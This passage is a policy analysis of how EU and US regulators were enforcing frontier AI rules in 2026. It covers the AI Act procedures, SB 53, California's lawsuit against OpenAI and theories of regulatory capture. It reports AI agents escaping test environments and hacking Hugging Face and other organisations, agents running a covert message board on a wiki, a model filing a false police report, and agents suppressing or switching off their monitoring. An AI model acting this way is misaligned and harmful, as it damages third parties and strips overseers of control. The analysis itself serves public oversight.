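If the Commission opened a case about these incidents, OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply because the models were still in testing. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, also argue that the current rules leave out research, testing and development, and they want the EU to close the gap.

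The Commission disagrees. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one official said the Commission would not apply the rules to a test as such, but that they do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Regnier made much the same argument to the news agency AFP. The argument depends on showing an effect in the EU, and Hugging Face is an American platform, which may be why the November questions included which incidents took place in Europe.

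The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on whether developers can be fined for what happens before release. Until it does, a developer that expects to win on that question will assume a fine is unlikely, even if the evidence against it is good.

### From evaluation to fine

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the detailed rules for a case. These rules came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers.

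If a developer's written answers leave officials unsure whether its safeguards work, the Commission can decide to evaluate the model. Its decision must specify the access it wants, the technical conditions and the deadline. Access can include the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that runs it and anything else the developer's employees can reach. Where necessary, the Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see what officials are testing.

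The Commission can hire outside experts for the evaluation. Before appointing them, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of the best have presumably worked for developers recently, so checking for these ties could leave the Commission with even fewer to choose from.

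If the evidence points to a breach, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine without first evaluating the model. In an urgent case, it can impose interim measures before opening proceedings if its first impression is that the developer has broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which makes them the Commission's quickest severe option.

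Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The developer then has:

- at least 21 days to reply, with the option of asking for more time;
- up to 50 pages for its written observations, not counting annexes of evidence;
- access to the documents that the findings mention, minus other parties' business secrets;
- access to most of the unredacted file for outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance, and who may not pass the contents on to the company.

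The Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks binding commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, only a limitation period. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach, or of the day a continuing breach ends. A request for information, a request for model access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. For example, if a developer stopped breaking a rule on 1 September 2026 and received a request about it on 6 November, the Commission could fine it until November 2031. Further requests or invitations could extend that to September 2036.

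These long periods protect the Commission against developers that stall, but they also weaken the fine as a deterrent. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine that a developer expects to pay in five years has a present value of only about 62% of its amount.

### Staff and "constructive dialogue"

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, which is close to the 36 evaluators Stan reported. AFP later put the total at around 125, but the two totals may count different kinds of staff, so they are weak evidence that the office shrank. The extra posts planned for 2027 still depend on the EU's budget for that year.

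The compliance team has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, and the office's other work is growing. The Digital Omnibus made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Since 2 December, the office has also shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

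The office can also call on the scientific panel, whose 60 members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Virkkunen convened it on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their agents. But the members are outside advisers and can't do the daily work of reading replies and building a case.

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its small staff on the developers with the most capable models, and to examine biological and loss-of-control risks without waiting for a visible warning. The August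 requests partly matched what she wanted because they came early, but many of them concerned copyright. The November questions were much closer, although they came after incidents had occurred.

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers. A good practical argument for this is that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a conversation takes fewer staff than an evaluation. Virkkunen's account of the August requests suggests that dialogue works better with formal powers behind it. The office sent requests to companies that had ignored its informal questions but spared some developers that were already talking to it, which gives those developers a reason to keep talking.

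The record before August is less encouraging. After a year of what Mätzler calls a very cooperative approach, dozens of companies had still not published a training summary or answered questions about copyright. The Commission then sent formal requests, and within eleven weeks Virkkunen reported that every company had replied. The threat of a fine probably helped. The Commission told AFP that the information developers had handed over showed the rules were working, but Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge how good the replies were.

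In November, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, also asked for the capacity to check what developers say about their computing use and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would be comparing one set of company statements with another, however many requests it sent.

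### How long first fines took under other EU laws

Four months without a fine is normal by the standards of the EU's other digital laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, the Digital Markets Act limits the market power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act addresses illegal content and other risks on online services.

| Law | Duties enforceable from | First major fine | Time taken |
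|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | 21 January 2019: Google, €50 million, from France's regulator | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | 23 April 2025: Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | 25 August 2023 | 5 December 2025: X, €120 million | 27 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 4 months so far |

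A more useful comparison at this stage is how soon the Commission opens its first formal case. It opened one within three weeks under the Digital Markets Act and within four months under the Digital Services Act, against X. The AI Office is therefore slightly slower than the Commission was under the Digital Services Act and much slower than it was under the Digital Markets Act. If the AI Office opened a case in January 2027 and took as long as the Commission took with Apple or X, the first fine would come between early and late 2028.

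The AI Office has good reasons to be slower. The Digital Services Act team was larger and had experience from competition cases, as Christoph notes. The Digital Markets Act mostly gives platforms specific instructions, and anyone can see whether Apple lets app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of a model is harder to establish, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Developers of many older models also have until August 2027 to comply. The lack of a fine before 2028 will be weak evidence about the AI Office's willingness to act, but if it has not opened any cases by the end of 2027, these reasons will be much less convincing.

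The Commission has meanwhile used its other laws against AI products and large American companies. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. On 2 December it used the same law to ask Google, Apple and Meta about apps that generate fake nude images. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Counting only AI Act cases therefore understates how much the Commission does about AI, though none of these actions concerns the catastrophic risks that the Act's safety rules address.

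### The GDPR in Ireland

The eight months in the table make GDPR enforcement look faster than it usually was. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads the case. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. France could fine Google in 2019 only because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question.

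Ireland's Data Protection Commission first fined a large technology company in December 2020, more than two and a half years after the GDPR took effect, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Critics, including members of the European Parliament, saw Ireland as the bottleneck for enforcement across the EU.

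Helen Dixon, who headed the Irish regulator until 2024, replied that the big inquiries raised legal questions no court had settled, and that companies had a right to fair procedures. A rushed decision could be overturned on appeal. Other countries' regulators also had to review Ireland's draft decisions, and their objections could add months. Later fines were much larger: €225 million for WhatsApp in 2021 and €1.2 billion for its parent company, Meta, in 2023. The Irish regulator said in its annual report for 2022 that it had imposed two-thirds of that year's fines across Europe.

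Those totals are better evidence against the charge of leniency than against the charge of slowness, but other regulators deserve some of the credit for them. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and raised the fine to €225 million only after the European Data Protection Board, through which national regulators settle their disputes, ordered an increase. In the Meta case, Ireland had proposed stopping the company's data transfers to the United States without a fine, and the board ordered it to add one.

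The AI Act avoids the bottleneck at Ireland's regulator by letting the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models directly, which Christoph considers an advantage over the GDPR's 27 national systems. But it lacks the checks that partly made up for Ireland's reluctance. If the AI Office is slow, no national regulator can fine the developer under these rules the way France fined Google, and no board of other regulators can order a larger fine if the Commission imposes a small one.

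## What American regulators have done so far

By early December 2026, no American regulator was known to have sought a penalty under a law written for frontier AI. California had sued OpenAI after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, but under general laws on business conduct and public nuisance. Alabama had demanded documents from OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national agency for consumer protection and competition, was conducting an inquiry into several developers.

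### SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a lighter successor to SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics objected that SB 1047 would create new liability for AI-related harms and force developers to build in a way to shut down their models. SB 53 relies instead on developers' own frameworks and incident reports, and protects employees who raise concerns.

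In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Anyone can check the basis of the accusation. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: offensive cyber capability; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

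OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models against its separate Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, and it said the newer document explains how such practices fit regulatory requirements. If a court accepted that argument, the tests could count even though the tiers are missing. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project. Cyber risk tests do not fulfil a promise to assess whether a model might escape human control.

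Even if the Midas Project is right, the fine would be small for OpenAI. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, OpenAI would pay $3 million for three releases. If a court counted each of the twelve missing tiers separately, the fine would be $12 million, which OpenAI earns in about two hours at $50 billion a year.

No SB 53 suit over these releases had become public by early December. Less than three months had passed since the accusation, so this is weak evidence that Attorney General Rob Bonta is unwilling to sue. The episode is better evidence that SB 53 makes some breaches easy to detect. The law had made OpenAI publish its promises, so the Midas Project could find a possible breach by reading public documents. But the Midas Project can't sue for the penalty, so even an easily detected breach may go unpunished.

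### An attack outside SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into its servers, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

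Other developers found that their models had done similar things. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* by LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. LawAI also lists Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute among those that announced serious failures to contain their agents. It cites an Axios report that developers and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something outsiders would consider problematic, a much wider category than breaking into another organisation's computers.

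*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is probably part of the reason. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if there is a foreseeable risk that one incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The agents carried out this kind of cyberattack, but nobody has reported harm on that scale.

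In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. It asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request was probably in OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company was already strengthening its safeguards and the new requirements would also apply to its competitors.

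OpenAI's proposal was also narrow. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well but would leave out other incidents. LawAI reports that OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a covert message board. An Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Neither incident obviously exposed anyone's confidential information.

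### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack by early September. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico, he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI broke those commitments, Bonta may have a claim that doesn't depend on SB 53.

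At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said at the time that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

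About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by any state over the cyberattacks. He sued even though AI investment had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

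The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties that the state may name later.

Bonta argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public. The company had said that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but Bonta says it deliberately removed safeguards from models in testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. That incident would be strong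 evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading if the company knew of the access at the time, but better evidence of poor monitoring if it found out only later.

A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing this way. This claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so it could succeed even if OpenAI's public statements were accurate. But it may be hard to prove, because the known incidents affected particular organisations, and the attacks on power grids and hospitals that the state warns about are still only a possibility.

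Much of the case concerns whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Bonta says it could, and points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented. Both may be partly right, because a company can expect a capable model to try to escape without expecting hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on another firm. If the court counts OpenAI's old warnings against it, other developers' lawyers may advise them to publish fewer warnings. That would be bad for regulators, who get much of their knowledge of the risks from developers.

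### The 80 incidents and the missing answers

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

The meaning of the figure of 80 incidents has shifted as people have repeated it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while his office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". But an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately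 confirmed cyberattacks. Nor are all 80 known to have broken the law. The figure is better evidence of how little outsiders knew before the state began asking questions.

Bonta says OpenAI still hasn't answered those questions properly, and accuses it of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarises this as a charge of obstructing state investigations.

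OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Since the attack it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps don't fully answer Bonta, who objects that OpenAI mostly sent him material it had already made public. In September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it is unsure how important they are. But Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

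Bonta can't fine a developer himself for an incomplete answer, as the European Commission can, but the lawsuit lets his lawyers demand documents and testimony under a judge's supervision. His complaint names eight lawyers from his office besides himself. In 2025 he also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for cases under the new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

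OpenAI also replies that the state has singled it out over a problem "every major AI lab" has found. The disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta largely support its point that the problem is widespread. They probably won't help it much in court, since similar conduct by competitors does not make a company's own conduct lawful. But they raise the question of why Bonta sued only one developer.

A few days earlier, four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, filed a broader complaint. They accused Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same Unfair Competition Law, and asked for an injunction. Private groups can sue under that older law but not under SB 53. Because no regulator brought the case, it should not count towards the state's enforcement record.

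The state has not proved any of its allegations in court, and no ruling had become public by early December. In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Penalties and orders

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They would match the $192 million cost of the four-week delay in the earlier example only if the state proved 38,400 violations by each defendant.

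The total penalty could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers, so it might ask the court to count each misled customer as a separate violation. The penalty for 100,000 customers would then be $500 million. The state has also asked for disgorgement and the return of any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.

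The orders Bonta wants may matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is asking the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments. An order could be expensive if it made OpenAI delay tests until the new safeguards were ready.

A judge might struggle to write an effective order. In early October OpenAI reported that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. It later published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. An order that only requires developers to have a monitoring system could therefore do little good. It would need to specify how well the system must work and who checks it, and the court would probably need outside experts for both.

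### What the choice of law shows about SB 53

A breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could therefore try to use a breach of SB 53 to support his case without seeking SB 53's own penalties. The caption of his complaint does not cite SB 53, and International Business Times UK's account of the two claims does not mention it. The $2,500 penalty also comes from the Unfair Competition Law.

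The older law has two advantages for the state. It can apply to what a company does while it is still developing a model, even if the harm is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. It also allows a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. But the older law's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times smaller. Bonta's decision to use it anyway suggests that wider coverage and court orders mattered more to him than higher fines, or that he doubted a claim under SB 53 would succeed.

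Some of his allegations concern conduct close to what SB 53 regulates, so his choice does not prove that the law was irrelevant. He says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. NPR reports that he also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Whether these allegations describe breaches of SB 53 would depend on which policies OpenAI ignored and what it did to its employees.

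Relying on general law also leaves developers unsure of their duties. A developer can read its own framework to see what it has promised, but it can't look up which safeguards make a test of a dangerous model "fair", and may not find out until a judge decides. This uncertainty can make a cautious company safer, but it can also lead a company to spend money on legal protection that does nothing for safety. If California amended SB 53 to cover models in training, as OpenAI has asked, developers would have clearer duties, and the state could still use the older law against dangerous conduct that the amendment missed.

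### Other states and the federal government

In August, before California acted, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the July attack. It relied on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, so Alabama, like California, did not need a frontier AI law to start investigating. Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models. In September a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress asking for immediate regulation of the largest AI models and their developers.

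In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, gives dangerous medical advice, and encourages paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law and common law.

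The chatbot suits concern serious harms from conversations with a product already on sale, while the frontier safety laws mainly address catastrophes such as a large cyberattack or a loss of control. Adding the eight chatbot suits to California's would inflate the count of frontier safety suits from one to nine. For the same reason, Bonta's investigation of sexual images made with xAI's Grok, which he opened in January, should be counted separately.

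In November, Congress was still debating AI regulation, including a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. The FTC already enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry, although the FTC may have widened its questions afterwards.

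Members of Congress can demand answers and hold hearings, but they can't fine a developer. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Testimony like this could help legislators decide what a monitoring rule should require and help state lawyers decide what to ask for in court.

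The main public actions by early December 2026 were:

| Enforcer | Target | Subject | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | OpenAI | Frontier safety: loss of control and cyberattacks during testing | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Sued on 16 November; no ruling reported |
| Alabama Attorney General | OpenAI | Frontier safety: the July attack | Law against deceptive trade practices | Subpoena issued in August |
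| FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | Frontier safety | Not announced | Official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September |
| Senator Hawley | OpenAI | Frontier safety: the July attack | Congressional oversight | Inquiry opened in September |
| Eight states | OpenAI | Chatbot harms to users | State law | Sued in October |
| California Attorney General | X and xAI | Sexual images made with Grok | Not announced | Investigation opened in January |

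## Conditions under which political support for enforcement weakens

Regulators in Europe and California acted against frontier developers within months of an alarming attack and during an investment boom. They may find it harder to act once the alarm or the boom has passed. Economists and political scientists have long studied why governments are lenient with the industries they regulate, and their theories identify conditions that outsiders can watch for. Each condition makes leniency more likely for reasons other than risk, though none proves that a particular decision was political.

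### Few companies with a lot at stake

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation that benefits them, because they care about it more than anyone else does. A company that could lose millions from a rule has good reason to study it, hire lobbyists and help friendly candidates. A voter has hundreds of issues to follow and little to gain from any one of them.

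Suppose a testing rule costs each of five developers $200 million a year and reduces risk by an amount worth $10 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The public gains $3.3 billion a year and the developers lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a developer could spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat the rule and still come out ahead, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a rule worth $10 a year to them.

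A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives each of them a reason to fund an opponent. Stigler argues that the legislator can't offset this with votes from people who mildly dislike oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, because few people base their vote on those issues. Enforcement is probably more exposed to this problem than legislation, since voters are more likely to hear that a law has passed than that an official has extended a deadline.

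The main objection to expecting support for enforcement to weaken is that a regulated industry may face organised opponents. Stigler accepted this and found that American states with many livestock farmers, who pay for vets, were slower to license vets. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry among the groups whose income AI threatens, and expects them to press any central AI regulator to slow the technology down. However, these groups may do little for safety. For example, a rule that a lawyer must check every AI-drafted contract protects lawyers' fees without making a model less likely to escape its developer's control.

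Stigler's own statistical tests on licensing gave weak results. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising explanation of regulation but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

### What AI policy experts said in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented study of how AI companies influence policy. It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe.

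In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, as a way the industry influences AI policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, ten named influence over academics, and nine named companies' control over what officials know. Only four named donations and gifts. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, but the majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

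One interviewee described how weak enforcement can become normal. Officials sometimes went ten years without acting on breaches of older laws, such as Facebook letting advertisers target housing adverts by race, because they neither understood the technology nor had the staff to pursue them. By then, companies had built their systems around the lack of enforcement.

The study's sample was small and not random, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy before asking which mattered, and the counts may partly reflect that list. The counts measure what experts considered important, so a tactic that 15 of them named may have changed very little. Interviewees had less to say about enforcement than about legislation, probably because the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU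 were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, is more critical and treats AI companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law.

### Why protection may follow profits

Stigler's argument doesn't explain why regulated industries rarely get everything they want. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman explained this by assuming that officials seek as much political support as possible from producers and consumers combined.

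In Peltzman's model, an official sets a price. A higher price wins support from producers by increasing their profits, but loses support among consumers. Each extra dollar of profit wins less support than the one before, so the official stops raising the price when a further increase would gain no more support than it would lose. The resulting price is between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

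The same reasoning works for safety if the official chooses how strictly to enforce a rule. Let e be the share of the rule that the official enforces, from 0 to 1. Developers would earn P without enforcement, and full enforcement would cost them C, so they keep P − Ce. A simple formula for the official's support is

support = ln(e) + ln(P − Ce)

The first term is public support and the second is developer support. The logarithms make each further gain worth less than the last. Support is highest when e = P/(2C), if that value is at most 1, so the official enforces more strictly when developers earn more.

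If full enforcement costs $8 billion and developers would earn $10 billion without it, the official enforces 62.5% of the rule and developers keep $5 billion. If their earnings before enforcement then fall to $6 billion, the official enforces only 37.5% and they keep $3 billion. Looser enforcement reduces their loss from $4 billion to $2 billion. If a boom instead raised earnings before enforcement to $14 billion, the official would enforce 87.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Peltzman's argument that regulators protect producers more in a downturn and consumers more in a boom.

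OpenAI and Anthropic made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so for them P is better understood as what investors expect the company to be worth. In a boom that figure is very large, and a six-week delay barely changes it. In a downturn it falls, and a company that needs new funding to cover its losses may run out of money. A profitable developer could survive a delayed release with lower profits, whereas a loss-making one might miss a funding round and have to close, so officials would be under more pressure to relax enforcement for the loss-making company. On this model, firm enforcement during the 2026 boom is weak evidence of what regulators will do when funding is scarce.

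The model is difficult to apply for two reasons. A regulator that cares only about risk may also do less in a downturn, because developers train fewer large models. And a public that blames an industry for a crash may want it treated more harshly. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes how Hungary's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks after the financial crisis but kept its deals with German carmakers.

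### Dependence on the industry

A government that relies on an industry for taxes, jobs and investment has a reason to protect it even if the industry doesn't lobby. Political scientists call this structural power.

California is the clearest case in AI. According to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it (about $183 billion) linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The state sued one of those two companies in November. The newspaper says California received about 90% of all American venture capital, but also that it received three times as much as all other states combined, which would be about 75%.

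The state collects tax revenue from venture capital only after it is invested, when companies pay their staff and when people sell their shares at a profit, so a fall in AI valuations could quickly reduce the state's income. Officials would then be more anxious to protect the industry at the same time as Peltzman's model predicts looser enforcement.

California sued OpenAI, so financial dependence doesn't rule out enforcement. One reason may be that the Attorney General is elected separately and does not have to balance the budget. Dependence may have more effect on the governor and legislature, who have to balance the budget and also decide how much money the Attorney General's office gets.

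Governments and companies can depend on each other. Culpepper discusses research on Ireland, where every government had to consider what Silicon Valley firms wanted, while those firms relied on Irish tax policy and on Ireland to argue for them in the EU. This gave Ireland a motive to be lenient with the companies whose privacy cases it handled slowly. But the motive doesn't show that the data regulator acted on it, and the legal difficulties its head described could also explain the delays.

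### Threats to leave and rival countries

A developer that dislikes one state's rules can threaten to move to another. Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only one part of an integrated market. He argued that if the junior executives of a single state organised to raise their salaries, employers would recruit elsewhere.

Officials may give in when a developer threatens to leave the state, because the state could lose jobs and tax revenue. They may do so even if moving would do little to free the company from the rule. Whether moving would help depends on what the rule applies to. If a rule covers only models trained in the state, a company can avoid it by training elsewhere. But New York's duty to file a disclosure statement applies to any large developer that operates a frontier model in the state, so a company that moved its offices would still have to file unless it gave up its customers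 there.

National governments hear a similar argument about rival countries. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that it can win an "AI arms race" with China. This argument presents a company's compliance cost as a national loss, and companies can use it against any rule.

The argument that enforcement would let a foreign rival take the lead may be correct. If the rival's systems are less safe, delaying a domestic developer could increase the total risk, and an official who eased enforcement for that reason would be responding to risk. Making that case properly requires estimating how long the rule delays the developer, how far behind the rival is and how much more dangerous its models would be. The argument is much weaker against duties that take little work. Reporting an incident,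 for example, takes a few days of staff time at most, which can hardly decide a race between countries.

### Low attention and fading attention

Companies also get their way more easily when the public pays little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely paid attention to the rules and political parties mostly stayed uninvolved. Organised managers made the rules instead. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, and thinks campaign donations mattered less.

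The main finding of the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is the attention that voters and the press pay to an issue. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of the Enron scandal, which turned accounting firms' conflicts of interest from a technical question into a public one. Business then lost most of its ability to shape the outcome.

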